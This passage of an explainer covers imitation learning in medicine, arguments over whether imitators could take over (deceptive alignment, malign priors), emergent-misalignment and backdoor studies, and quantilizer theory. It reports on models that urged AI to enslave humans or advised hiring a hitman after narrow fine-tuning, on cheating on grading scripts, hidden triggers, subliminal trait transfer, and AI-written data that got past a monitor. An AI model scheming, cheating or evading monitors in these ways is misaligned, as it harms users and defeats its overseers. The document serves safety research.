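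### Keeping the policy close to the doctors'

Gottesman and colleagues advise researchers to consider only treatments that doctors have given often enough to evaluate, and policies similar to the doctors' own. A learner can still identify which of the doctors' existing choices work best.

*Optimizing Loop Diuretic Treatment for Mortality Reduction in Patients With Acute Dyspnea* (Lee, Tang and colleagues, 2025) followed this approach closely. Its policy decides each day whether a patient should have a loop diuretic, a drug that removes excess fluid from the body. The researchers made the policy avoid choices that doctors were unlikely to make and situations with little data. They also made it leave the decision to the doctor wherever the choice seemed to make little difference to survival.

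The finished policy sorted patients into 60 states. It deferred to doctors in 36 and recommended the majority's choice in 22. In the remaining two, it always recommended a diuretic, which doctors had given only about a third of the time. The effective sample size was 3,168 out of 6,805 hospital stays. When the researchers removed the rule about deferring to doctors, every policy they trained had an effective sample size below 10% of the validation data.

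| Policy | Records used in the test | Effective sample size | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sedative dosing (Lee, Chung and colleagues) | 2,531 | 3.33 | 0.13% |
| Stroke drugs (Rhee) | 44,894 | about 94 | 0.21% |
| Learned sepsis policy (Gottesman and colleagues) | 3,855 | at most 25 | 0.6% |
| Doctors' most common sepsis treatment (Gottesman and colleagues) | 3,855 | at most 167 | 4.3% |
| Diuretics, stays that included either of the two disputed states (Lee, Tang and colleagues) | 2,152 | 550 | 26% |
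| Diuretics, all stays (Lee, Tang and colleagues) | 6,805 | 3,168 | 47% |

The stroke policy made only two decisions per patient, but its effective sample size was still tiny, partly because doctors seldom gave some of the treatments. The diuretic policy did much better on this measure because it mostly chose the same treatments as doctors, but there was less evidence for the patients whose treatment it would have changed most.

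Those patients also account for most of its estimated benefit. Across all stays, estimated mortality fell from 6.2% to 5.7%, though the interval just included no change. In stays that included one of the two disputed states, it fell from 3.8% to 2.2%. Lee, Tang and colleagues describe this kind of evaluation as a preliminary step for choosing policies worth testing on new patients.

Other recent studies restrict the learner less effectively. *Realistic CDSS Drug Dosing* (Zou, Feng and colleagues, 2025), by a group that included several of the OVISS researchers, limited norepinephrine to a range of doses that doctors could use in practice. But the learner could still give vasopressin to anyone at any time, even though a treatment that is common in the records as a whole can be rare for a particular kind of patient. Doctors gave vasopressin 38.8% of the time, while the learned policies gave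 it between 12.4% and 100% of the time, depending on how the researchers set up the dosing choices. The policies that always gave it had little or no penalty for straying from the records.

A stronger penalty doesn't remove the need for a reliable evaluation. Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Optimization of glucocorticoid administration in patients with sepsis using reinforcement learning*, used the pessimistic algorithm CQL to set steroid doses. They judged the result by fitted Q-evaluation alone, which gave the new policy 1.94 and the doctors 1.84. The doctors' figure looks too high. The reward was 1 for survival and −1 for death, and 38.6% of patients died, so the average was about 0.23. Smaller daily rewards could add at most 0.15 a day for seven days, bringing the total to less than 1.3. Unless the calculation counted survival more than once, the method overestimated the doctors'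 policy, whose results were already known.

### Clinical trials

Medicine allows exploration under the rules of a clinical trial. Patients, or relatives acting for them, consent to take part. Experts must be uncertain which treatment is better, a condition called equipoise, so that doctors don't knowingly give anyone worse care. The organisers decide in advance what results would make them stop the trial early, such as signs of harm or little chance of a useful answer.

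A randomised trial assigns treatments by chance, so unrecorded differences between patients tend to even out across the groups. It also avoids the problem of a small effective sample size. If a policy makes ten decisions in a row for each of 1,000 patients in a trial, all 1,000 provide evidence of how well it works. In the records of 1,000 patients whose doctors agreed with the policy half the time, only about one patient would have been treated as the policy recommends at all ten decisions.

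Trials have answered questions about fluids in sepsis that records had left open. Nguyen and colleagues report that aggressive fluid treatment was associated with worse breathing and more deaths in a trial in Africa. A trial in better-equipped hospitals compared a standard approach with giving less fluid and starting vasopressors earlier, which is broadly what the AI Clinician recommended. Mortality was similar in both groups, and the organisers stopped the trial for futility after enrolling about two-thirds of the planned patients. This result makes a large average benefit from such a change less likely, but it doesn't refute the AI Clinician, which adjusts doses to each patient.

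Trials are slow and expensive, and records can help researchers choose what to test. With the usual 80% power and 5% significance level, a trial would need about 35,000 patients per group to confirm that the diuretic policy lowers mortality from 6.2% to 5.7%. A trial that enrolled only patients like those in the two disputed states would need about 1,800 per group, if the estimated effect there is right.

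Most trials compare treatments fixed in advance, but a trial can also let a reinforcement learner adapt its choices as results arrive. Kalimouttou and colleagues cite the REINFORCE trial, published in 2024, which used reinforcement learning to personalise messages to patients about taking their medication. Exploration is much easier to permit here than in vasopressor dosing, because a badly chosen message does little harm and the next one can be better.

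## Is imitating humans safe in itself?

An imitator can do harm by copying people badly, as the early driving programs did when small errors carried them off course. One that copies people well might still be dangerous, either because people are dangerous or because the computation needed to predict them is. Cohen and Hutter (2025) argue in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* that an advanced imitator would be very unlikely to cause human extinction. They also helped prove that an agent guaranteed to become optimal ends up destroyed or incapacitated, and they regard highly capable reinforcement learning agents that plan far ahead as an extinction risk. They want regulators to restrict those agents without placing the same restrictions on imitators.

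### No person has taken control of humanity

No human has ever gained total control over humanity, and very few would let everybody die if they did. A system that took control and then caused or allowed extinction would be unlike humans in both respects, so it would be an extremely poor imitation and easy to tell from a real person. Training penalises the system when its predictions differ from what people did, so on this argument an imitator gets safer as its imitation improves.

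However, the penalty for rare acts is small. Suppose an imitator behaves exactly like a person in all but one conversation in a million. Its average log loss per conversation rises by about a millionth, too little to notice, and a test of 100,000 conversations would miss the problem 90% of the time. Over a billion conversations, the imitator would misbehave about a thousand times.

But a takeover would require many unusual acts that all serve the same end. If it required ten, and each had an independent one-in-a-million chance, the chance of all ten would be $10^{-60}$. Random error is therefore not a realistic cause of extinction. Something would have to coordinate the errors, and most of the objections that Cohen and Hutter answer describe a process inside the imitator that could do so.

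A simpler problem with the argument is that no human has ever had the ability to take total control. Plenty of people have wanted more power than they could get, so history is weak evidence of what a person would do with the opportunity. An imitator with that opportunity would have to extrapolate far beyond its training data. The claim about extinction holds up better, since most people who wanted to rule the world would still want other people in it, though tyranny would remain possible.

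An imitator might never get the opportunity to do serious harm, because it copies people's limited abilities along with their habits. In that case it is safe because it is weak, and the fair comparison is with other systems of equal ability. But a developer could run a million fast copies of one imitated expert, and together they could do things that no single person has ever done.

### A planner inside the predictor

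The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky argued in *Dreams of Friendliness* (2008) that even a system built only to answer questions would behave like an agent. In Cohen and Hutter's version of the argument, predicting well requires choosing what to think about next, and some part of the system has to make those choices with accurate prediction as its goal. Most goals are easier to achieve with more resources, so this part would do best by taking control of humanity and using all resources to improve its predictions.

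Cohen and Hutter reply that such a planner would see no reason to interfere with the world, because it would believe that its choices affect only the calculation it is steering. It could instead believe that they affect a physical computer on Earth, and through it the rest of the world. Both beliefs fit everything that has happened so far, because engineers build computers so that an unfinished calculation has no outside effects. But the first belief is much simpler, so the planner would adopt it. Even a planner that knew a great deal about Earth would need an extra rule to connect its choices to one particular machine.

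The reply is weakest on how much that extra rule matters. Cohen and Hutter show that the second belief is more complicated, but they don't estimate by how much. A model trained on text about computers and language models already has most of what it needs to form that belief. The reply also assumes that the calculation runs in isolation until the answer is ready. A language model that searches the web or runs programs before answering affects the outside world partway through and sees the results.

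In 2016, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano described a stranger way that an idealised predictor could fail. The predictor considers every computer program that could have produced its data, and gives each one a weight that halves with every extra bit of length, a scheme known as the Solomonoff prior. *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign*, an essay that restates the argument, points out that a very short program can specify a universe in which intelligent beings arise. Those beings might guess that somebody is using such a predictor. They could then output exactly the data it has seen, followed at a critical moment by a false prediction that serves their own interests. No amount of data can rule this out beforehand, because the beings' output matches the data until they choose to deviate. The risk therefore depends on how much weight their program had to begin with.

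Cohen and Hutter reply that the beings would have to pick a world to copy, presumably one that is important and easy to exploit. A program that picked from such worlds directly, with no beings in it, would produce the same data and should be shorter. If leaving out the beings saves 20 bits, the program that includes them gets about a millionth of the shorter program's weight.

This reply depends on the direct program being shorter. "Important and easy to exploit" is a difficult idea to express in code, whereas beings who arose from simple physical laws could work it out for themselves. Nobody has shown which program is shorter. In *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument*, a former sceptic describes moving some way towards Christiano's view. According to Cohen and Hutter, Christiano thinks it possible, rather than likely, that the argument applies to the systems people will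 build. Neural networks don't consider every possible program, so this objection seems the furthest from current practice.

An argument about deceptive alignment applies more directly to neural networks. Cohen and Hutter adapt it from a 2019 paper by Evan Hubinger and colleagues. Training might produce a network that contains a planner with its own goal. The planner would know that it is in training, and that training will alter it if the network predicts badly. To avoid this, it would make the network copy humans faithfully until the developer put the network into use, and only then pursue its own goal, so tests before release would find nothing wrong.

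Cohen and Hutter first object that the examples in the 2019 paper concern reinforcement learning agents. They then argue that the planner would have no reason to believe in a world that continues after the next training update, because that belief doesn't help the network predict. They also argue that to copy people, the network must have a part that works out what a person would do, so the planner's only job during training is to approve that part's answer every time. They write that a rock could do that job. Training should therefore replace the planner with a constant "yes", or reuse its parameters for something that improves the predictions.

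Cohen and Hutter admit that this last reply is not conclusive, because it depends on the network's architecture. It is most convincing when the planner and the imitating part use separate parameters. If they share parameters, Cohen and Hutter still expect the planner to fade, much as a network trained on two tasks gets worse at one after training on that task stops.

It is unclear how quickly a planner would fade. If its approval works like a standard S-shaped switch that is already 99.9% on, the training signal is about 250 times weaker than for a switch that is half on, so training could end before the planner disappeared. The reply about beliefs is also weaker for language models, because their training data includes many descriptions of how developers train and release language models.

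### Copying someone who has goals

In *Imitation learning considered unsafe?* (2019), David Krueger worried about an error in copying rather than a hidden planner. People plan, so a good imitator of human decisions will probably learn something like human planning, but its copy won't be exact. For example, a person might look only a few years ahead, while the imitator learns to plan the same way with no time limit. Such an imitator could have reasons the person never had for gathering resources and power.

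Cohen and Hutter reply that planning without limits doesn't fit the data, because even the most painstaking human effort looks nothing like taking over the world to ensure that a task gets finished. A system capable enough to take over the world should also be capable enough to detect the difference. It also shouldn't infer that people plan like humans in most situations and optimally in a few, since that is a needlessly complicated explanation of the whole dataset.

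But limited and unlimited planners may make the same choices in every recorded situation. Suppose one physician cares about a patient's health over the next month, and another cares about lowering blood sugar in all patients forever. Both order the same insulin dose, because the dose is all they can choose. They would act differently if the hospital gave them control of its budget, but an imitator trained on insulin records has no data that distinguishes them. Broader data help a great deal because they include people who control budgets, but they can't include examples of people using powers that nobody has ever had.

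A network might also be more dangerous halfway through training than at the end if it learns the general idea of planning before it learns the human limits on it. Krueger was unsure how serious the whole problem was, and noted that small mistakes in imitation might be harmless.

Even a perfect imitator may itself need to plan. Suppose a new kind of insulin goes on sale after the physician's records end. To predict what the physician would prescribe, the imitator has to infer what the physician wants for the patient and work out which dose would achieve it. In familiar cases it can copy the physician's habits. The less a case resembles the data, the more the imitator's behaviour depends on the goal it has inferred, and the more damage it can do if that inference is wrong.

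In a related argument, Yudkowsky claimed in 2023 that a system able to simulate a person's means-end reasoning must be able to reason that way itself. Cohen and Hutter reply that working out a plan is different from carrying it out. A predictor might work out which emails a person would send to get some computers manufactured, but no computers get made unless somebody sends the emails. This is a good reply for a system that only makes predictions, but it is much weaker for an AI agent, because the developer has connected the agent's output to an email account.

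The agent's safety then depends on how well it has copied the person's goals and limits. Imitation has an advantage over reward here. As a person becomes more capable, they get better at pursuing their own aims, whereas a more capable imitator should only become a closer copy of the original person. But an imitator trained on a fixed record will keep pursuing the aims the person had when the record was made, even if the person has since changed their mind.

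### When imitation makes a model worse

In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) used supervised training, with no trial and error, to make OpenAI's GPT-4o imitate 6,000 answers to programming requests. Each answer consisted of code with a security flaw and no comment or warning. On new programming requests, the trained model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time.

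The researchers then asked it questions unrelated to programming, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. On a selected set of these questions, 20% of its answers were misaligned, compared with none for the original GPT-4o. It said AI should enslave humans, and it advised a user who was fed up with her husband to hire a hitman. The rate was about 50% for the newer GPT-4.1 after the same training.

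Models trained on secure code did not change in this way, and neither did models trained on the same insecure code when the user had asked for it, for example to teach a security class. Betley and colleagues therefore suspect that the model picks up on the apparent intent behind the answers. Training a model to slip flaws into other people's programs may teach it to act like someone who wishes them harm.

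The effect also occurs without the training that turns a base model into an assistant. A base model from the Qwen family, trained on the insecure code, gave misaligned answers more often than the assistant version did, although the researchers had to put their questions inside a piece of code to get usable answers. This matters for Cohen and Hutter's argument because a base model is the closest thing in use to a pure imitator of human text.

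The effect varies a lot between models. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) reproduced it in GPT-4o, where misalignment on the study's own benchmark rose by 13.4 percentage points. But only two of 12 openly available models, the very large DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B, showed it in both training runs, and six never showed it. Models that were better aligned at the start also tended to deteriorate more.

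The insecure programs were synthetic, so the experiment tests imitation, but not of humans. According to Betley and colleagues, other researchers also found broad misalignment after training models on incorrect answers written by humans, though those models often became incoherent as well.

These results are evidence against the assumption that a capable imitator will copy people well. Most people who write insecure code are careless or rushed and don't want AI to enslave anyone. The training answers covered only programming, and the model generalized incorrectly to the rest of the character.

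This resembles another objection that Cohen and Hutter consider, from a 2022 story by the writer Gwern Branwen. In the story, a language model comes to believe that it is the superintelligent villain of a tale about AI and acts the part. Cohen and Hutter reply that a human author can describe a villain who takes over a fictional world but can't write a plan that would work in the real one, so a system that imitates the author can't either. The reply fits Betley's models quite well, because Betley and colleagues describe the harmful behaviour as diffuse and not directed at a goal, unlike a coordinated takeover.

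Cohen and Hutter's argument doesn't rule out ordinary human wrongdoing, and a model can get someone killed without planning to take over the world. People commit fraud, give reckless medical advice and sabotage their employers, so a model that does these things may be imitating them accurately. The argument could therefore be right about extinction even if the model is unsafe to sell.

### Bad examples among good ones

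Mixing bad examples with plenty of good ones can hide this damage without fully preventing it. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) tested this by training models on insecure code mixed with harmless, helpful conversations in various proportions. DeepSeek-V3.1 appeared aligned on standard tests at every proportion. But when the prompt set up a programming context, it gave misaligned answers, and it did so more often when the training data contained more insecure code. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 behaved similarly. The models had learned to behave well in contexts like those of the good examples, and the standard tests covered only those contexts.

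Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found in *Homeopathic Learning* that good examples can even strengthen the effect of bad ones. They trained Qwen3-8B, a small language model, on sets of 970 examples. In some of these examples, an assistant cheated on a minor task under a prompt that told it to care only about passing the grading script. Such prompts are meant to stop cheating from spreading by tying it to an explicit instruction. The other examples were the model's own honest answers under an ordinary prompt.

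When every training example was a cheat, 6.7% of the model's answers to unrelated questions were misaligned under the cheating prompt, compared with 4.3% before training. When only 20% were cheats, the rate rose to 15.7%. The same model's rate under the ordinary prompt was 4.5%, so a developer who tested it in the usual way would have seen almost no sign of the problem. Training a model on the cheating examples alone to check their effect would have revealed little more.

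The proposed explanation is that the model needs contrasting examples. If all the examples contain both the task and the special prompt, nothing in the data shows which of the two goes with the bad behaviour. Honest answers to similar tasks without the prompt show that it goes with the prompt. The model then learns a backdoor, meaning behaviour that appears only when a particular trigger is present.

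A more artificial experiment shows how strong the effect can be. The researchers told a copy of Qwen3-8B to answer only in German, then had it continue lists of numbers for a user called Michael. The lists contained no German. A second copy trained on 5,000 of these lists never answered in German. When the researchers added 100,000 ordinary lists written for other users to the training data, it gave German answers to 72% of questions that mentioned Michael and to none of the others.

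Clarke and colleagues offer a simple formula for the share of the behaviour that gets through:

$$L=\frac{1}{1+\dfrac{c}{n_p}+\dfrac{c}{a+q\,n_c}}.$$

Here $n_p$ is the number of bad examples, $n_c$ is the number of good ones, and $q$ measures how similar the two kinds of task are, from 0 to 1. The constants $a$ and $c$ represent how strongly the original model resists linking the behaviour to the task and to the trigger, respectively. With illustrative values of $a=50$ and $c=1{,}500$, and identical tasks ($q=1$), 5,000 bad examples transmit 3% of the behaviour by themselves and 76% when 100,000 good examples are added. If the good examples are unrelated to the bad ones ($q=0$), adding more good examples has no effect.

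The formula fits the general pattern but not every result. Gemma-3-4b-it, one of the two language models tested, learned to answer in German from bad examples alone once it had about 50,000 of them. Both models were small, and the researchers built the bad data themselves, so the size of the effect in a leading model is unknown.

Screening for bad examples is also difficult. In *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research*, Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues (2026) describe a test at Anthropic in which a Claude model wrote training data that passed a monitor similar to the company's own but still made a small research model misaligned. Claude could practise against the monitor, whereas ordinary data isn't produced that way, and monitoring is only one of Anthropic's defences. But a developer who relies on human records as a safety measure needs a way to tell that the records are safe. These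 experiments suggest that it is hard to do so by inspecting examples one at a time, or by testing one part of the data without the rest.

### Demonstrations written by AI

Cohen and Hutter's argument depends on facts about humans, so it doesn't apply to a model that imitates another AI system. Many training sets now contain text that AI systems wrote. If reinforcement learning shaped one of those systems, its text may include strategies that no human would have used. A model that imitates this text learns from the results of another model's exploration, even though it doesn't explore itself.

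A model can also learn a rare cheat much faster by copying it than by discovering it alone, which may take a very long training run. In Khalifa and colleagues' arithmetic game, a small share of cheats among the examples the models copied was enough to prepare most of the larger models to cheat once reinforcement learning began.

Removing the visible cheats might not be enough. The German experiment is an example of subliminal learning, in which a model passes on a trait through data that seem unrelated to it. Betley and colleagues saw something similar when they told a model to be evil, had it continue lists of numbers and trained GPT-4o on the results without the instruction. GPT-4o then gave misaligned answers, most often when the question's format resembled the training data. A filter could have caught part of the problem, because some of the numbers had obvious associations, such as 666,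 but the lists from the German-speaking model contained no such clues.

Clarke and colleagues cite research in which one model's tendency to hack its environment passed to another through subliminal learning. Subliminal learning requires both models to start from the same base model, so the risk is greater when a developer trains a new model on the output of a closely related model than on demonstrations from an unrelated system.

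Some developers, including DeepSeek and the team behind Kimi, train a single model on the output of several specialised ones. If the programming specialist has learned to cheat and the others have not, its output serves as the bad examples, with programming as the trigger, and the others' honest work provides the contrast. Clarke and colleagues warn that the combined model might misbehave only when programming, so tests on other subjects would miss the problem.

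A developer who wants the protection of human data therefore has to know who produced the data. That is fairly easy for recorded driving or hospital charts from before doctors used AI advice. It is much harder for internet text, and a quantilizer that draws on a base model trained on such text would inherit whatever the model learned from the AI-written part. Where the sources are known, Clarke and colleagues suggest removing or standardising anything that identifies them, such as templates and tags, before mixing the data. They have not yet tested whether this works.

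## What does a quantilizer guarantee?

A perfect imitator performs about as well as the people it copies. To get better results, a developer could rank the imitator's possible actions by a proxy reward and always take the top one, but that brings back reward hacking. In 2016, Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposed a compromise called a quantilizer. It picks at random from the better-ranked actions, and Taylor proved a limit on how much harm this selection can add.

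### Picking from the top fraction

The designer starts with a base distribution $D$, which gives each action a probability. MIRI's *New paper*, which announced Taylor's work, suggests weighting actions by how likely a human is to take them. The system ranks the actions by proxy reward, then works down from the top until the included actions have a combined base probability of $q$. It picks one of these at random, in proportion to their base probabilities. An included action with base probability $D(a)$ therefore has probability $D(a)/q$, and an action below the cut-off has none. An action that straddles the cut-off gets whatever probability is left over.

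Suppose the physician doubles the standard insulin dose in 1% of cases and the proxy scores the double dose highest. With $q = 0.1$, the top tenth consists of the 1% of doses that are doubled and another 9% that are standard, so the quantilizer doubles the dose 10% of the time. With $q = 0.01$, the top hundredth contains only double doses, so the quantilizer always doubles the dose.

At $q = 1$, the top fraction is the whole distribution, so the quantilizer is an imitator. As $q$ approaches zero, only the highest-ranked action remains, so the quantilizer becomes an optimiser that can choose only actions that appear in the data. If the physician never gave ten times the normal dose, the quantilizer won't give it at any value of $q$.

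### The limit on hidden costs

Let $c(a)$ be the hidden cost of an action, meaning any harm that the proxy reward leaves out. It can be zero but not negative. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, gives a short proof that the quantilizer's probability $Q(a)$ for any action is at most $D(a)/q$. Multiplying by the cost and adding up over all actions gives

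$$\sum_a Q(a)\,c(a)\;\le\;\frac{1}{q}\sum_a D(a)\,c(a).$$

The quantilizer's expected hidden cost is therefore at most $1/q$ times that of the base distribution, or ten times for $q = 0.1$ and a hundred times for $q = 0.01$. The designer doesn't need to know which actions are harmful. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares this to picking an apple at random from a large heap with one rotten apple. The pick is very likely safe even if nobody has inspected the apples, whereas optimising as hard as possible might select the rotten one.

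No strategy with the same guaranteed limit on expected cost earns more expected proxy reward than a quantilizer. If a strategy takes some action 50 times as often as the base distribution does, and all the hidden cost lies in that action, the strategy's expected cost is 50 times the base's. So a strategy that keeps expected cost to at most ten times the base's, whatever the costs turn out to be, can't make any action more than ten times as likely. Under that cap, a strategy earns the most proxy reward by giving the highest-ranked actions as much probability as the cap allows until no probability is left, which is what a quantilizer does.

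Carey points out that some familiar ways of combining imitation with reward have no such limit. For example, an agent could always choose the action with the highest weighted sum of proxy reward and closeness to the demonstrations. If the base distribution is uniform over a million actions, the chosen action becomes a million times as likely.

The guarantee describes the worst case, in which the proxy ranks the most harmful actions highest. If the ranking is unrelated to the hidden costs, the quantilizer's expected cost is the same as the base distribution's. A quantilizer keeps the highest-scoring actions even though an extreme score is often a sign of an error. Discarding them would help if the designer knew that the errors were concentrated there, but Taylor's guarantee assumes no such knowledge, and the hidden cost could just as well lie slightly further down the ranking.

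### Many decisions

Suppose one of 1,000 equally likely actions is a disaster, and the proxy reward ranks it highest. An imitator takes it once in 1,000 decisions on average, and an optimiser takes it every time. A quantilizer with $q = 0.1$ picks at random from the top 100 actions, so its chance of disaster is 1 in 100.

| Independent decisions | Chance of disaster, imitator | Chance of disaster, quantilizer with $q = 0.1$ |
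|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 1% |
| 5 | 0.5% | 4.9% |
| 50 | 4.9% | 39.5% |
| 500 | 39.4% | 99.3% |

The quantilizer's risk stays within ten times the imitator's throughout, as the theorem requires. But once the imitator's risk has reached a few per cent, that bound allows the quantilizer a risk of tens of per cent. The quantilizer takes on as much risk in five decisions as the imitator does in 50, so a developer who is satisfied with its safety in one decision may not be satisfied with its safety over a week of work.

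The ratio can also grow if the harm comes from a combination of actions. Say three drugs are harmless separately but deadly together, and a physician prescribes each one to 1% of patients, independently of the others. One patient in a million gets all three. If the proxy scores each drug highly, a quantilizer that makes the three decisions separately with $q = 0.1$ prescribes each drug to 10% of patients, and one patient in 1,000 gets the deadly combination. The risk grows a thousandfold because each of the three decisions can multiply it by ten.

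The designer can restore the original limit by ranking whole courses of treatment and picking once from the top tenth. At most one patient in 100,000 would then get all three drugs. However, a course in the top tenth overall may contain many unremarkable decisions, so the system performs somewhat worse.

Vanessa Kosoy's *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* (2018) extends quantilizing to many-step tasks where the next state depends only on the current state and action. It shows that a computer can find the right policy in polynomial time, so the calculation isn't fundamentally harder than ordinary optimisation. The method generalises the case where each decision's hidden harm is independent of the others, so it can fail to limit harm that arises only from a combination of decisions.

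### When imitation or optimisation has the better guarantee

Taylor's limit counts only hidden costs, but an action can also have benefits that the proxy leaves out. Carey allowed for both by writing an action's true performance as $U(a) + I(a)$, where $U$ is the proxy reward and $I$ is everything else the designer cares about. Carey assumed that the demonstrators do reasonably well on $I$, meaning that its average over their actions is at least $-k$. Which strategy has the best guarantee depends on how large $I$ can be.

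| What the proxy leaves out | Strategy with the best guarantee | Guaranteed average performance |
|---|---|---|
| Harm of any size, no benefits | A quantilizer | Its average proxy reward, minus $k/q$ |
| Benefits of any size, harm of at most $c$ | Optimisation or imitation | The highest proxy reward minus $c$, or the demonstrators' average proxy reward minus $k$ |
| Harm and benefits of any size | Imitation | The demonstrators' average proxy reward, minus $k$ |

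Suppose the demonstrators' average proxy reward is 50, the highest possible is 100, and $k$ is 1. If no action can do more than 20 points of hidden harm, optimisation guarantees 80 and imitation guarantees 49, so optimisation is the better choice. If an action can do up to 60 points of hidden harm, optimisation guarantees 40, so imitation is better. Carey's result implies that a quantilizer between these two extremes never has the best guarantee here.

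When harms and benefits can both be of any size, every departure from imitation is risky. A system that departs from the demonstrators' behavior must take some action more often than they did and another less often. The first might do great harm and the second great good, so effects that cancelled out in the demonstrations would no longer do so.

This is why small acts with large downstream effects are a problem for quantilizers. For example, one of 100 equally likely actions might unexpectedly save 100 lives, while another might unexpectedly kill 100 people. Picking among them at random causes no net loss of life on average. If the proxy ranks the harmful action in the top ten and the helpful one lower down, a quantilizer with $q = 0.1$ causes ten deaths per decision on average. Taylor's theorem still holds, because expected deaths from the harmful action rise from one to ten, but it doesn't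 cover the loss of lives the helpful action would have saved. MIRI lists this among the weaknesses Taylor identified.

How much this matters depends on the job. An insulin dose mostly affects one patient, and the unexpected good it can do is limited. Carey's last case looks more realistic for decisions about which companies to fund or which research to publish, because those decisions can have consequences that nobody traces back to them.

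### Carey's experiments

Carey tested quantilizers on three computer tasks with deliberately faulty proxies. In the first, a car in a valley had to reach a finish line as quickly as possible, but the proxy rewarded it for being far to the right. In the second, a one-legged robot had to hop forward without falling, and the proxy was how far it leaned forward at the ankle. Leaning correlated with performance in the human demonstrations. The third was a pinball game with the ordinary score as the proxy. Players can raise that score by trapping the ball between two bumpers and nudging the table to keep it there, a tactic that the true reward penalised.

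Agents trained to maximise the proxy failed in all three tasks. The car stayed on the right-hand hill without finishing, the robot leaned forward and fell over, and the pinball agent trapped the ball.

To build the quantilizers, Carey ranked recordings of people doing each task by their proxy reward and trained a network to imitate only the top fraction. There were 901 recordings of the car, 3,835 of the robot and 380 of pinball. The quantilizers earned more true reward than the proxy-maximising agents in all three tasks. Only the robot quantilizer with $q = 0.01$ clearly beat plain imitation of all the recordings. Robot quantilizers with larger values of $q$ hardly improved on imitation, and the car and pinball quantilizers did somewhat worse than it.

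The theory had predicted almost the opposite. Pinball was the only task where a quantilizer had a guarantee, because it was the only one where the unstated part of the reward could do harm but no good. Carey notes that the guarantee applies to an exact quantilizer, whereas these networks approximated one from a sample of recordings. The samples were also small, with the top 1% amounting to about 38 recordings of the robot, nine of the car and four of pinball. In pinball, lowering $q$ didn't even consistently raise the proxy score, so the networks were probably failing to learn the selected behaviour. An imitator that strays from the recordings by mistake can also do things that no demonstrator did, and the $1/q$ limit doesn't cover those.

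The experiments used three simple tasks with five training runs per setting, so they are weak evidence about how larger systems would behave. They suggest that selecting good demonstrations avoids the worst reward hacking but is worthwhile only if enough demonstrations remain to learn from.

### Where the base distribution comes from

A quantilizer's guarantee is relative to its base distribution, so it is only as good as that distribution. *Embedded Agency* asks where "trusted" distributions would come from, and the usual answer is a model trained on human behaviour. Adam Jermyn's *Quantilizers and Generative Models* (2022) considers a language model trained on human text and prompted to describe how a good person would accomplish some task. Sampling many answers and keeping the best would give something close to a quantilizer.

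Even a single sample might describe the plan of someone who only thinks they are good. As $q$ gets smaller, the selection favours increasingly unusual authors. In Jermyn's example, the model might imitate a more capable biologist than any now alive, or a deceptive AI pretending to be a biologist. Jermyn concludes that quantilizing adds little to the underlying model, since whatever makes it more powerful also makes it more dangerous. A commenter on the post objects that quantilizers should instead be compared with systems that have no human-like base, since they are meant to be safer than those systems for tasks that need only mild selection. The commenter worries more about an unsafe base distribution than about the risk added by selecting from a safe one.

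Existing language models are plausible examples of an unsafe base. If one in 1,000 of a model's answers to a programming task passes the test by cheating, a quantilizer with $q = 0.01$ could cheat in one answer in ten.

A related worry is that a system looking for good results might hand the job to a more dangerous system that maximises the proxy. According to MIRI, a quantilizer would avoid this if such delegation is very unlikely under the base distribution. That assumption was more plausible in 2016 than it is now, because software engineers now routinely start reinforcement learning runs, and doing so may be an ordinary action for a model trained on their work.

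The base distribution can also be too narrow to be useful. If an accurate model of the physician predicts a dose of eight units with near certainty, the top tenth of its distribution is also eight units, so the quantilizer just imitates the physician.

### Choosing and checking $q$

The designer has to choose $q$ by hand, and the best choice depends on the hidden cost of the base distribution. Suppose the average proxy reward is 50 across all the demonstrators' actions, 80 across the top 10% and 95 across the top 1%. If the unstated part of the reward can only lower the total, the guaranteed performance is as follows.

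| Average hidden cost in the base, $k$ | Imitation ($q = 1$) | $q = 0.1$ | $q = 0.01$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 49.9 | 79 | 85 |
| 1 | 49 | 70 | −5 |
| 5 | 45 | 30 | −405 |

A designer who thinks $k$ is 0.1 would choose $q = 0.01$. If $k$ is actually 1, that choice guarantees only −5, far worse than imitation. The designer can't calculate $k$ from the proxy, because $k$ measures what the proxy leaves out. In *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017), Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues studied a quantilizing agent for tasks with many steps, and they too had to set its threshold in advance. They left open when an agent could adjust the threshold itself as it learns. According to Carey, their analysis covers ergodic problems, in which an agent can get from any situation to any other, so it doesn't apply to irreversible mistakes.

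Testing the base distribution can give a rough upper limit on the risk of disaster. If a developer samples 100,000 actions from it and finds no disasters, the true rate is below about 3 in 100,000 with 95% confidence. A quantilizer with $q = 0.01$ then has a risk of at most 3 in 1,000 per decision. The same test would give no limit for an optimiser. However, 3 in 1,000 is still far too high for a system that makes thousands of decisions a day, and the test works only for disasters that a person can recognise from the sampled action.

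Off-policy evaluation is easier for a quantilizer than for most new policies when the harm shows up in records. With one decision per patient and $q = 0.1$, about 1,000 of 10,000 recorded patients got a treatment in the top tenth. They all have the same weight, so the effective sample size is 1,000. If the quantilizer makes ten separate decisions per patient, only about one patient in ten billion would have had a top-tenth treatment every time, so the records provide essentially no evidence. If it ranks whole courses of treatment instead, the effective sample size is 1,000 again.

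### Best-of-n sampling

LessWrong's *Quantilization* describes the quantilizer as more of a theoretical tool than a design people could build. Language-model developers widely use a close approximation, best-of-n sampling, which returns the highest-scoring of $n$ independent answers from a base model.

Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, worked out the exact probability of each answer. Let $p$ be the base model's probability of giving a particular answer, and $F$ the probability that a random answer scores no higher than that one. If no two answers have the same score, best-of-n returns it with probability

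$$F^n-(F-p)^n .$$

The first term is the chance that all $n$ draws score no higher than this answer. The second is the chance that they all score strictly lower, in which case the answer isn't among them. The difference is at most $np$, because best-of-n can return an answer only if at least one of the $n$ draws produced it. So no answer becomes more than $n$ times as likely, and the expected hidden cost grows by at most a factor of $n$, the same limit as for a quantilizer with $q = 1/n$.

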